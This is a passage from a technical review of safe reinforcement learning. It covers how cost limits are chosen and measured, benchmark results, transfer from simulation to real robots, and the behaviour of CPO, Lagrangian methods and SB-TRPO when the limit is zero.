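On PointGoal1, the algorithms that learned the task had much shorter unsafe runs. In the last third of training, SAC-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.10, or about 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, while TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.39. Their final returns were 25.7 and −1.6, respectively. TRPO-Lagrangian looks about twice as safe on final mean cost (27, against 57 for SAC-Lagrangian), but its longest unsafe runs lasted about four times as long. These results fit the idea that unproductive robots get stuck, although Eckel and colleagues did not test it directly.

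They also compared algorithms in Circle2D, a small task they designed in which a point has to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. In the hardest version, CPO and a method that constrains the tail of the cost were both unsafe on 11% of training steps. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and the other method's was 0.50. CPO's final policy did worse, however, with a mean cost of 8.3, above the limit of 5, while the other method's was almost zero. Which method is safer depends on whether training takes place somewhere it can do harm.

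An unsafe policy can have a low EMCC. In another version of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest value late in training, 0.18, because it had learned to cross the forbidden zone by the shortest route. Its final policy took nine unsafe steps per episode, and nine consecutive steps out of 50 give exactly 0.18. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measure together with the cost curve, which stayed above the limit in this case.

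Dividing by episode length also corrects for episodes that end early, since a robot that falls over ends its episode and stops adding to its cost. Early in training on Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than another method, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76).

The same distortion can affect collisions. In the navigation task in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each step within half a metre of an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, and a collision ends the episode. A robot that crashes at once can therefore have a lower cost than one that passes close to several obstacles safely. The constrained method with the lowest average cost in the paper's tests, 1.17, collided in 4.0% of episodes. The paper's own method had an average cost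 of 1.52 and collided in 1.7%. The difference in collisions is within the variation between seeds, but the costs do not establish which robot crashes less.

### What a larger benchmark adds

Limited computing time is one reason for short training runs and small numbers of seeds. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that runs both the simulator and the learning on a graphics processor. At its peak, it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. They trained seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps each and usually with ten seeds.

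With this much training, several methods kept the mean cost close to the limit of 25 without losing much reward. On the easiest version of Point Goal, an unconstrained agent earned a reward of 36.6 at a mean cost of 100. PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, and FOCOPS earned 37.2 at 25.1. CRAX's tasks differ from the originals, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Tetteh and Fleming's, but they suggest the high mean costs in the earlier study were avoidable.

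Tomilin and colleagues did not report whether the tails improved as well. They ran 128 evaluation episodes per policy and published the mean. They could also have reported the worst tenth of those episodes with almost no extra work, and their simulator is fast enough that they could have done the same with 10,000 episodes.

A policy counts as safe here if its mean cost is below 25, but passing or failing this test can be weak evidence of how good the policy is. PPO-Lagrangian passed in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, the best record of any method. One of its passes was on the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet off the ground. The robot met the limit because it had not learned to walk, and it earned a reward of 0.0. FOCOPS, by contrast, failed on Point Goal with a cost of 25.1. The best policy under a binding limit uses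 the whole allowance, so a method that works as intended ends up very close to 25, where small fluctuations determine whether it passes. On two other tasks, the easiest level hardly tests safety, since even the unconstrained agent stayed within the limit.

Final scores also leave out violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured the average strong violation of four methods, which counts only the excess over the limit. On a task in which a humanoid has to run below a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training, including P3O, which exceeded it by more than 25 on average over the whole of training. PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier had smaller violations than plain PPO-Lagrangian wherever either exceeded the limit, which supports Stooke and colleagues' case for PID control.

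CRAX users can change the limit. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

They also measured how much results depend on the number of seeds. The 95% confidence interval around a final score extended about 40% on either side of the mean with three seeds, and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to produce similar scores. Tetteh and Fleming's three-seed averages may be about as uncertain. Estimates of a tail are usually less stable than estimates of a mean.

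### From simulators to physical machines

Simulated benchmarks are good for comparing algorithms under identical conditions and for finding failures. If a method can't keep its costs down in a simulator, where it can train for millions of steps without hurting anyone, there is little reason to trust it on a physical machine. Success in a simulator is weaker evidence, because the physical machine may behave differently from the simulated one. An unsafe step in Safety-Gymnasium also doesn't correspond to any particular injury, so a mean cost of 25 can't be converted into an accident rate.

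He and colleagues tested a policy on a wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory laid out like their simulation. They had trained the policy with a limit on the worst tenth of episodes. The robot collided in 8.0% of 500 physical trials, compared with 1.7% in simulation. They attribute the drop in performance to sensor noise and delays in the robot's motors.

The calculated "safety rate" hardly changed, going from 99.1% to 99.2%. This is the share of visited states in which the robot would avoid a collision over the next control interval, despite small errors in its observations. The calculation assumes an idealised model of how the robot moves, and most states in any trip are uneventful, so a figure averaged over states can stay the same while collisions per trip rise almost fivefold.

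An average limit can fail in the same move from simulation to hardware. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot with domain randomisation, the usual precaution, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. The policies met the cost limit in simulation and broke it by a wide margin on both machines. As and colleagues prove a bound that shows how this can happen:

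real J_c ≤ simulated J_c + (γL/(1 − γ)) × (average mismatch)

The mismatch is the distance between the simulator's predictions of the next state and the real next state. L measures how sharply expected future cost changes between nearby states. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large excess.

SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever differently configured simulators predict different next states. It kept both the car and the four-legged robot within the cost limit, in five trials per policy for the car and ten for the robot. That is enough to reveal a large violation of the limit on average cost, but far too few to measure the cost in the worst tenth of trials.

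Disagreement between simulators also can't reveal something that all of them leave out. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that moves people and objects, including from a bed to a wheelchair. It reports that the simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so policies learned to push on it with forces that would have tipped over a real one. Running more versions of that simulator would not have exposed the problem, because the chair would have stayed upright in all of them. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a robot may place objects as accurately on hardware as in simulation while exceeding its force limits. A cost that counts only misplaced objects would miss the excess force.

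An operator with a safe policy in service can check a new one before switching to it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this by reweighting records of the old policy. Suppose the delivery robot currently takes the short route on 25% of trips, and a new policy would take it on 40%. Each recorded short trip then counts 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 times. If 10,000 recorded trips include 50 collisions, all on the short route, the estimate for the new policy is 50 × 1.6/10,000 = 0.008 collisions per trip. The operator switches only when there are enough records for the upper confidence bound on the new policy's collision rate to fall below the limit of 0.01.

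Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying a policy that breaks the limit stays below a chosen level, however many updates the operator makes. A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, though it can increase the number of records needed. Their tests used deliberately miscalibrated simulators. The proof assumes that the first policy is safe and that the new policy is never too much more likely than the old one to take the same sequence of actions. The guarantee still covers only expected cost, so a policy with CPO's results on PointGoal1, a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139, could pass under a limit of 25.

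## Why the limit is hard to choose

Most results on Safety Gym and its successors use a cost limit of 25 per episode. The number comes from Ray and colleagues, who set it for every constrained training run in their 2019 experiments. They list it with other training settings, such as neural network size and steps per batch, and give no reason for it.

They did not derive the limit of 25 from a safety requirement, and it is hard to see how they could have, because they combined all the hazards in a task into one cost. A step in a hazardous area, a nudge to a vase and a press of the wrong button each count as 1. A benchmark only needs a shared limit that makes safety compete with reward, and 25 has mostly done that. Tomilin and colleagues still used it in 2026 for very different tasks, such as a humanoid moving under a low ceiling and a robot arm reaching across a cluttered surface. The designer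 of a real system has to choose a limit for that system.

### From a requirement to a number

Suppose a company requires its robot to have at most one collision in 10,000 hours of operation. The robot's controller chooses an action ten times a second, so 10,000 hours contain 360 million steps. If a collision costs 1, the limit depends on how the training algorithm adds up cost:

| How cost is added up | Limit equivalent to one collision in 10,000 hours |
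|---|---|
| Average per step | 0.0000000028 |
| Plain sum over 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 0.0000028 |
| Plain sum over 10,000 steps (17 minutes) | 0.000028 |
| Discounted sum over a long run, γ = 0.99 | 0.00000028 |
| Discounted sum over a long run, γ = 0.999 | 0.0000028 |

The benchmark limit of 25 per 1,000 steps is about nine million times as high as the corresponding figure here.

Ma and colleagues give the formula for the discounted rows. If a fraction f of steps are unsafe, spread evenly over an episode of N steps, the discounted cost is

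f (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ)

With f = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about 2.5, which corresponds to the benchmark limit of 25. Ma and colleagues used the same conversion in their experiments, turning a limit of one unsafe step in ten into a discounted limit of 10.

The conversion depends heavily on assuming that unsafe steps are evenly spaced. Twenty-five unsafe steps at the start of the episode have a discounted cost of 22.2, while the same 25 steps at the end have a discounted cost of 0.0012. A discounted limit of 2.5 therefore rules out the first pattern, which the plain limit of 25 allows. The discounted limit also allows a robot to be unsafe at all of the last 633 steps.

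Discounted and undiscounted cost scales are easy to confuse. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint on discounted cost, but compare undiscounted episode totals with the limit of 25. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, point out that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost, and that many tasks state the limit as an undiscounted sum per episode.

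Lim and Yoo also describe a newer version of the problem, which arises when thousands of simulators run in parallel. Each policy update then uses only a short stretch of each episode, and often no episode has finished. An episode that does finish includes costs from earlier versions of the policy. Lim and Yoo start the simulators at different points in the episode, so that every batch covers the beginning, middle and end, and add up the average costs of the stretches to estimate the cost of a whole episode. Without a step like this, the limit could have no effect. For example, if each stretch has ten steps and an unsafe step costs 1, no stretch can cost more than 10, so every policy would satisfy a limit of 25 applied to stretches.

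The same limit on a plain sum of costs is also stricter in a longer episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a total of 25 means that 2.5% of the steps are unsafe in a 1,000-step episode and 5% in a 500-step one. In a 25-step episode, a limit of 25 permits every step to be unsafe. The duration of a step matters too. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, a step lasts 0.008 seconds for the simple Point robot and 0.05 seconds for the four-legged Ant, so 25 unsafe steps take 0.2 seconds for Point and 1.25 seconds for Ant.

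### Stating the limit as a frequency

One remedy is to give each unsafe step a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0, then divide the total by the number of steps (or, with discounting, by their total weight) to get the share of steps that are unsafe. A limit of "at most 2.5% of steps" means the same in a long episode as in a short one, and people can discuss it without knowing about discount factors. Tomilin and colleagues, citing Roy and colleagues, say that people often find it easier to express the behaviour they want through constraints than through a reward, which is probably most true when the limit is a frequency.

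Frequencies work well for conditions that last, such as driving too fast or being in a hazardous area, but less well for momentary events such as collisions. If the designer doubles the number of control steps per second, the share of steps with a collision halves, although no collision has been prevented. Collisions should instead be counted per hour or per trip. The choice matters because a robot can halve its collisions per hour by standing still half the time, without reducing its collisions per trip. People still have to decide what counts as a violation, what to divide by, and how high a frequency is acceptable.

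A discounted limit can also serve as a substitute for a cap on the probability of any violation if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the time horizon is short enough. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) offers advice on choosing the discount factor and horizon, but describes that advice as heuristic.

### The price behind the limit

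Even a correctly converted limit implies an exchange rate between reward and accidents, such as the delivery robot's 200 per accident, and the same limit implies different rates in different places.

Suppose the operator expands to a second city where the routes have the same risks, but the short route earns 30 instead of 10. If the operator keeps the same limit of 0.01, it gives up (30 − 6)/0.02 = 1,200 in reward for each collision avoided there, six times as much as in the first city.

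The operator could instead set one limit for both cities together. With equal numbers of trips, the best policy would then always take the short route in the second city and never take it in the first. Two trips, one in each city, would earn 36 instead of 26 with the same expected number of collisions, but all the collisions would happen in the second city. An operator who thinks of the limit as a technical setting may not notice that choosing between shared and separate limits means choosing between higher earnings and equal protection.

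Ray and colleagues suggest that there is generally a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the limit corresponds to this point. This works for the temperature of a motor, since cooling it further is pointless once it is well below the level that causes damage. But going from two collisions per thousand trips to one prevents as much harm as going from three to two, so the only saturation point for collisions is zero, and any higher limit needs some other justification.

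### Impossible limits and limits with no effect

The lowest expected cost a policy can achieve may be unknown before training. If the delivery robot's long route turned out to have a collision probability of 0.012, the limit of 0.01 would be impossible to meet. A Lagrangian method gives no warning of this. The expected cost stays at least 0.002 above the limit, so λ rises at every update, and eventually the reward has almost no influence on the policy.

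The contrast between Tetteh and Fleming's short training runs and Tomilin and colleagues' long ones suggests that cost can also stay above the limit because training ended too soon. A cost that stays above the limit is therefore weak evidence that no policy can meet it.

A more direct test is to ignore the reward and minimise the cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this idea for agents that learn from recorded data. It defines V*(s) as the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state s. If V*(s) is at most the limit, some policy can keep the expected cost within the limit from that state. This would tell the designer which starting states make a limit impossible to meet, such as one where a car is too close to an obstacle to stop. In a large system, however, the designer has to estimate V*. If the estimate is too high, the designer may reject a limit that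 some policy could have met, and if it is too low, the designer may accept an impossible one.

Theorists often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) also assumes that the agent knows this policy's expected cost. An operator who already runs a cautious system can satisfy both assumptions, but the designer of a new system usually can't.

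A limit can also be too loose to have any effect, like the limit of 25 on two of Tomilin and colleagues' easiest tasks. Staying within such a limit is not evidence that a constrained method can enforce one.

Researchers can choose limits that are sure to have an effect by first training an unconstrained agent and setting the limits below its cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) does this to test its algorithm, FOCOPS, on running tasks with speed limits, using cost limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of the unconstrained agent's cost. Such limits are useful for comparing algorithms, but they would make a poor safety standard because an unconstrained agent that behaved more dangerously would lead to a looser limit.

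### Tuning the limit

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that the limit often takes much tuning and requires prior knowledge of the environment. They don't measure how much tuning, but the claim is plausible because a designer who doesn't know the range of achievable costs can only find a workable limit by trying several. The need for tuning also weakens an argument for constraints over penalties. Ramirez and colleagues count the training runs needed to find the right penalty, but finding the right limit may take several runs too.

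The designer's reason for changing the limit matters more than the number of attempts. If the agent learns nothing under a limit of 5 but does well under 25, the designer may settle on 25. The limit is then based on what the algorithm could achieve, and checking the policy against it reveals little about whether the system is safe enough. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that positive limits confuse the specification of the problem with a setting of the algorithm, and conclude that the limit for catastrophic failures should be zero. Ganai and colleagues also require zero cost wherever some policy can achieve it.

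A designer can also keep a positive limit as the specification and use a separate budget for training. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) starts with a budget looser than the desired limit so that the agent can learn the task. Training then alternates between stages that raise the reward and stages that lower the cost, while a further stage moves the budget towards the desired limit. The designer still has to choose that limit, and the method can't meet it if no policy can.

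### The same limit in a new place

Limits may be easier to carry over to a new task than penalties, as Ramirez and colleagues argue, but a limit that suits one environment may be far too strict or too loose in another. Tomilin and colleagues used the limit of 25 at all three levels of difficulty. The unconstrained agent stayed within it on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, one at the middle level and none at the hardest.

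A change in starting states can have the same effect even if the robot and its routes stay the same. When half of all trips leave from the safe second depot, the limit of 0.01 lets the robot take the short route on every trip from the first. Suppose the operator observes this behaviour and approves it. In a new city without a safe depot, the same limit allows the short route on only half the trips. Reproducing the approved behaviour there would require a limit of 0.02. The operator has to decide whether they approved the limit or the behaviour.

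Tomashevskiy makes a similar point about driving, where a safety margin that is adequate in light traffic may be unsafe in heavy traffic. His remedy is to recalculate a limit for every step:

step limit = (remaining budget / remaining steps) × traffic factor

The traffic factor is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps and a factor of 1, the step limit starts at 0.025. If the car has used 20 units by step 500, the limit falls to 5/500 = 0.01. When the policy proposes an action whose estimated cost is above the step limit, the system carries out a safer one instead. In four simulated driving tasks with varying traffic, this reduced the policy's average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%.

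Tomashevskiy's cost is graded and rises as the car gets closer to other vehicles. If the cost were instead 0 or 1, his formula would block every unsafe action until about 25 steps from the end. The unused budget of 25 would then raise the step limit to 1, and the formula would allow every unsafe action if traffic was light. The designer also still has to choose the total budget and how much weight to give to traffic.

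### Choosing the limit after training

If the right limit is unknown before training, the designer can train one policy for many limits and choose a limit later. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this by training a neural network on recorded episodes, with a target cost as an input. In tests, the actual cost followed the target closely and stayed below it, even for targets higher than any cost in the training data. A simpler policy, which imitated the recorded actions and also took the target as an input, performed worse with such targets, as its cost rose sharply in one task and its reward fell in others.

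*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) does the same for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent has a running balance that reflects its budget and the cost it has incurred so far. The algorithm learns a multiplier for each starting balance by running episodes from it and comparing their costs with the budget. One trained policy can then work under any budget in its training range. It outperformed all the methods it was compared with on 16 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, and matched or outperformed them on six tasks with speed limits. Some of this success may be due to its different constraint, which limits the expected excess over the budget instead of the average cost.

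Moghimi and Ávila Pires also ran one trained policy under a series of budgets and plotted its average return against the budget. The slope of the curve shows how much reward an extra unit of permitted cost would bring, which a designer usually can't see from the limit alone. The designer can use the curve to decide whether to permit that extra cost, and to reject budgets at which the agent achieves nothing. Someone still has to supply a sensible range of budgets before training, but a range is easier to guess than a single value.

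The curve shows how much reward must be given up for more safety, but not how much safety the operator owes to other people. A designer might choose the point where the curve flattens, because further risk brings little extra reward. If risky driving became more profitable, the curve would flatten at a higher level of risk, and the same rule would allow more accidents. An adjustable limit also weakens the argument that constraints improve accountability. Loosening a fixed limit means retraining the policy, which leaves traces, while an operator can loosen an adjustable limit by changing one input. A regulator might reasonably want that input locked, or at least want every change recorded.

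Researchers have applied the same idea to language-model agents with resource budgets. One method in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) learns a separate penalty for each budget, but caps the penalty so that a success that exceeds its budget never scores below a failure that stays within it. The cap reflects a human judgement about how heavily to penalize a violation.

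### Limits that relax at a price

Resilient constrained learning lets the limit move when it is too expensive to meet. The designer specifies a relaxation cost h(u) for raising the limit by u, and the algorithm chooses u to maximise

(best return under the limit d + u) − h(u)

For the delivery robot, the best return is 6 + 200(d + u). If h(u) = 50,000u², the marginal cost of relaxation is 100,000u, which reaches 200 at u = 0.002. The limit therefore moves from 0.01 to 0.012. In general, the limit relaxes until this marginal cost equals the multiplier, which is 200 here.

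This helps when no policy can meet the limit. If the long route has a collision probability of 0.012, an ordinary method has no solution at d = 0.01, but a resilient one does. However, the resilient method relaxes the limit beyond the 0.012 needed. The short route now earns 4 more than the long one and adds only 0.008 to the collision probability, so the multiplier is 500 and the limit rises to 0.015.

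As the example shows, the limit relaxes most where violations increase reward the most, which is awkward for safety work. Exceeding a battery budget for a large gain is sensible, but with collisions, people get the least protection where endangering them earns the most reward. The designer also has to choose h, an exchange rate between cost and reward, and avoiding that choice was a main reason for using a constraint.

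### Estimating the limit from data

Zuo and He's agent, which learns an unknown limit while it acts, receives a noisy reading of the limit at every step. It averages recent readings for each combination of state and action, over a window that lengthens as training goes on, so that it can follow a limit that changes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within

H √(4 ln(mSAHT/δ) / N)

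of the true value, where N is the number of readings for that combination. H is the number of steps per episode and also the highest possible limit, and m, S, A and T are the numbers of constraints, states, actions and episodes.

With one constraint, 20 states, five actions, five steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 20. After 80 readings the error bound is still about H, so the agent has no guaranteed information about the limit. To reduce the bound to a tenth of H, the agent needs about 8,000 readings for each state-action pair at each step.

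A person has to choose whether the agent acts on the strict or the lenient end of this range. The method also requires that the limit already exists and that the agent can learn it from its environment. A car in a foreign country might learn the speed limit from signs and fines, because a legislature has set one, but it cannot learn how many collisions residents ought to accept by observing their street.

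Human behaviour is another possible source for the limit. An algorithm can look for places that skilled people avoid even though going there would earn more reward, and infer that these places are forbidden. A cost function learned from human data still needs a limit, and an obvious candidate is the average cost of the people's demonstrations.

If human couriers made 1,000 trips on the robot's routes and had eight collisions, this limit would be 0.008 per trip. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.0035 to 0.016, so the operator could not tell whether the existing limit of 0.01 was stricter or looser than the couriers' true rate. Data from more trips would narrow the interval, but the operator would still have to decide whether the couriers were careful enough and whether a machine should be allowed as many collisions as a person.

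## Setting the limit to zero

An operator who can't say how many collisions are acceptable could set the limit to zero. This avoids the conversions that make other limits hard to state, because no collisions per step also means none per hour or per trip. It also avoids fitting the limit to what an algorithm can manage on each task. Wagner and colleagues report that an algorithm needs a violation level of around 17 to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, around 10 on one box-pushing task and well below 1 on running tasks.

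### Why a zero average rules out violations

Let C be the realised cost of an episode, and suppose costs are never negative. If the expected cost is zero, then for every k > 0

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k = 0

A positive cost is at least 1/n for some whole number n, and a countable union of events with probability zero has probability zero, so P(C > 0) = 0.

The converse also holds, because a cost that is zero with probability 1 has an average of zero. At this one setting, a limit on the average cost permits exactly the same policies as an absolute ban on violations. Discounting doesn't change this, because γ^t is positive at every step, so even a late violation makes the total positive. Clear days without violations also cannot offset violations in fog.

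He, Zhao and Liu (*AutoCost*, 2023) and Wagner and colleagues rely on this equivalence to aim for complete safety with algorithms designed for expected costs. But the equivalence holds only at exactly zero, and training gets close to zero without reaching it. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 1,000 adds about 0.00004 to the discounted cost, so a policy within 0.0001 of the limit could still commit a violation in every episode.

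### A multiplier that never falls

With d = 0, a Lagrangian method changes the multiplier λ in proportion to J_c alone, so λ rises whenever a batch of episodes contains a violation and never falls. Increases caused by violations early in training are therefore permanent, whereas under a positive limit, a λ that overshoots falls again once the policy is cautious enough to bring J_c below d.

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this destabilises training. While the agent violates the constraint, the gradient used to update its policy grows in proportion to λ. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ keeps the gradient small, but at λ = 1,000 it also reduces the reward's weight to about a thousandth of its original value.

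For the delivery robot, a high multiplier would do no harm in principle, since any λ above 200 selects the long route, which is the right answer at d = 0. Some other problems have no right multiplier. Suppose the robot can exceed a safe crawling speed by any amount v, which adds 10v to its reward and v² to its collision probability. With a penalty of λ per collision, the robot maximises 10v − λv² by choosing v = 5/λ. Raising λ from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the collision probability from one in 40,000 to one in four million, but no finite λ brings it to zero.

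Strict feasibility, which means that some policy has an expected cost below the limit, normally puts an upper bound on the correct multiplier. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) extends this bound to problems that change over time. But the bound doesn't apply at a limit of zero, because expected cost is never negative and so no policy is strictly feasible.

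Many guarantees fail for the same reason, including some described as "zero constraint violation". *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that can keep the excess over the limit at zero throughout learning, with high probability. However, the agent must already know a strictly safe policy, so the method can't work when the limit is zero.

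One solution is to remove the multiplier. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) builds on So and Fan's method, which sets a target z for how badly the agent may do at its task. The agent learns to minimise the larger of its worst safety violation and its shortfall from the target. A search then finds the most demanding z at which neither is positive. The method adds z to the objective instead of multiplying by it, so a large z doesn't inflate the gradient. The same settings worked on all eight simulated tasks, and small drones trained this way completed two joint tasks without a safety failure. However, the model has no random disturbances, which makes it much easier to require complete safety.

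### Standard algorithms at a limit of zero

Tairan He and colleagues tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym. Both brought their average cost down to 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither eliminated violations with a limit of zero, even after training had settled. The researchers then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. With a limit of −1, CPO eliminated violations, but its reward dropped sharply. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

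Their solution leaves the limit unchanged and adds a cost function, found by an evolutionary search over small neural networks, that warns the agent before it reaches a hazard. Agents trained with it had no violations and earned comparable reward. This is a good result, but no test can establish that the probability of a violation is zero. Even after a thousand episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about three per thousand episodes.

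Small positive limits can also cause problems. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a limit of 0.5 to test CPO and PPO-Lagrangian because both performed so poorly at smaller ones. Even at 0.5, CPO converged within a million steps on only two of the six test problems, and PPO-Lagrangian converged on none.

### How CPO gets stuck

CPO doesn't accumulate past violations in its multiplier, but its recovery step, which ignores reward, causes difficulty when the limit is zero. Achiam and colleagues meant this step for occasional errors, but here it can become the normal mode of training. An update within CPO's trust region can make an action very unlikely but can't give it probability zero, because that would make the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite. In a finite problem, if the initial policy has some chance of a violation, every later policy does too, so every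 exact update is a recovery step.

Wagner and colleagues show the consequence in an example with two decisions. In the first state, action a leads to a second state, and the agent can earn reward only by going there. In the second state, action a is unsafe and action b is safe. The best policy takes a and then b, which gives a return of γ and incurs no cost.

CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter the second state than it was at the start. Suppose an update did raise that probability. Undoing that increase while keeping the change to the second decision would give a lower cost, because fewer episodes would reach the state where the agent can go wrong, and the policy would stay closer to the old one. A recovery step has to be the update that reduces cost the most, so the original update can't have been one.

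For example, if γ is close to 1 and the agent starts by choosing each action half the time in both states, it enters the second state in 50% of episodes and acts unsafely in 25%. A large recovery step might lower the probability of the unsafe action in that state from 50% to 25%, but it would also lower the probability of entering from 50% to 40%, because staying away also avoids the cost. As further steps drive the probability of the unsafe action towards zero, the probability of entering settles at one third. The agent is then safe but earns only a third of what it could. It could by then enter the second state every time at almost no risk, but the recovery step does not reward it for doing so.

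### Asking for only part of the possible reduction

Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction β of the cost reduction available. Let c* be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region around the current policy π_k. The next policy is the one in that region with the highest reward that satisfies

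J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β (J_c(π_k) − c*)

Some policy always meets this condition, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery step. Setting β = 1 brings back CPO.

In the example, the large recovery step cuts unsafe episodes by 15 percentage points, from 25% to 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. With β = 0.75, SB-TRPO has to cut them by 11.25 points, to 13.75%. It can do this by halving the probability of the unsafe action and raising the probability of entering to 55%, since 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.1375. This changes the policy less than the recovery step does, so the trust region allows it, and the reward increases.

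Wagner and colleagues prove that in a finite problem with 0 < β ≤ 1, the expected cost converges to the lowest that any policy can achieve. If β < 1, the reward also converges to the highest among policies with that cost, so SB-TRPO approaches the best zero-cost policy if one exists. The proof works mainly by mixing policies. If the sequence settled on a lowest-cost policy with too little reward, mixing in a small amount of the best lowest-cost policy would stay within the trust region, satisfy the cost condition and increase the reward, so the sequence could not have settled there.

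The theorem assumes exact updates and describes only where training ends up. For neural networks, SB-TRPO computes one step that raises reward as fast as possible and another that cuts cost as fast as possible, then mixes them. Suppose the cost step would cut the cost by 2 and the reward step would raise the cost by 1. With β = 0.7, the required cut is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which a mixture of 80% cost step and 20% reward step achieves. If the steps are short enough, the mixture lowers the cost, and it also raises the reward as long as the cost step doesn't lower the reward.

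### Experiments with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with eleven other algorithms on the hardest versions of Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Every run lasted 20 million steps, with five seeds per result. The other algorithms had a limit of zero, and SB-TRPO used β = 0.75 throughout. In the table, "safe" is the share of episodes without a violation. "Safe reward" is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

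| Task | SB-TRPO: safe | SB-TRPO: safe reward | CPO: safe | CPO: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 |
| Point Button | 47% | 0.9 | 76% | −2.4 |
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 |

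CPO was clearly safer on four of the five Push, Goal and Button tasks, but it earned negative reward on all five. The Goal tasks reward movement towards the goal and penalise movement away from it, so a robot that never moved would have scored about zero, which is better than CPO's score. Recordings of Car Goal show CPO's robot keeping away from the area containing the goal and the hazards. Its updates also fit the two-state example, since most were at right angles to the direction that would raise reward or pointed away from it. On Hopper, however, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO.

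Lagrangian methods did poorly in other ways. TRPO-Lagrangian was safe in 33% of episodes on Swimmer and 60% on Hopper. PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier had negative safe reward on six of the eight tasks. PID control can damp a multiplier's swings, but its integral term can't fall when the limit is zero.

SB-TRPO has the best balance of safety and reward here, but it is still far from zero violations on the navigation tasks. On Point Goal, about a third of its episodes were unsafe, and its mean cost was 18, which would pass the customary limit of 25. These figures come from the last 50 episodes of training, when the policies still chose actions partly at random, so a version without the randomness might do somewhat better.

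Part of the result also comes from a separate design choice. SB-TRPO learns from the totals of actual episodes, while the other algorithms use critics, networks that predict future reward and cost. When Wagner and colleagues gave SB-TRPO critics on Car Goal, its safe episodes fell from 66% to 40% and its safe reward rose from 1.4 to 5.9. Raising β to 0.8 brought safe episodes back up to 62% and lowered the safe reward to 2.3. In theory, β does not affect where training ends as long as it is below 1, but in practice moving it between 0.6 and 0.9 trades reward against safety almost linearly. A designer who sets the limit to zero therefore still has to choose β.

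### The same algorithms with a limit of 15

Wagner and colleagues also reran four of the other algorithms on four tasks with a limit of 15. Safety fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The worst case was Swimmer, where the four algorithms had been safe in 33% to 99% of episodes and were now safe in fewer than 1%. A limit of 15 allows a little speeding in every episode.

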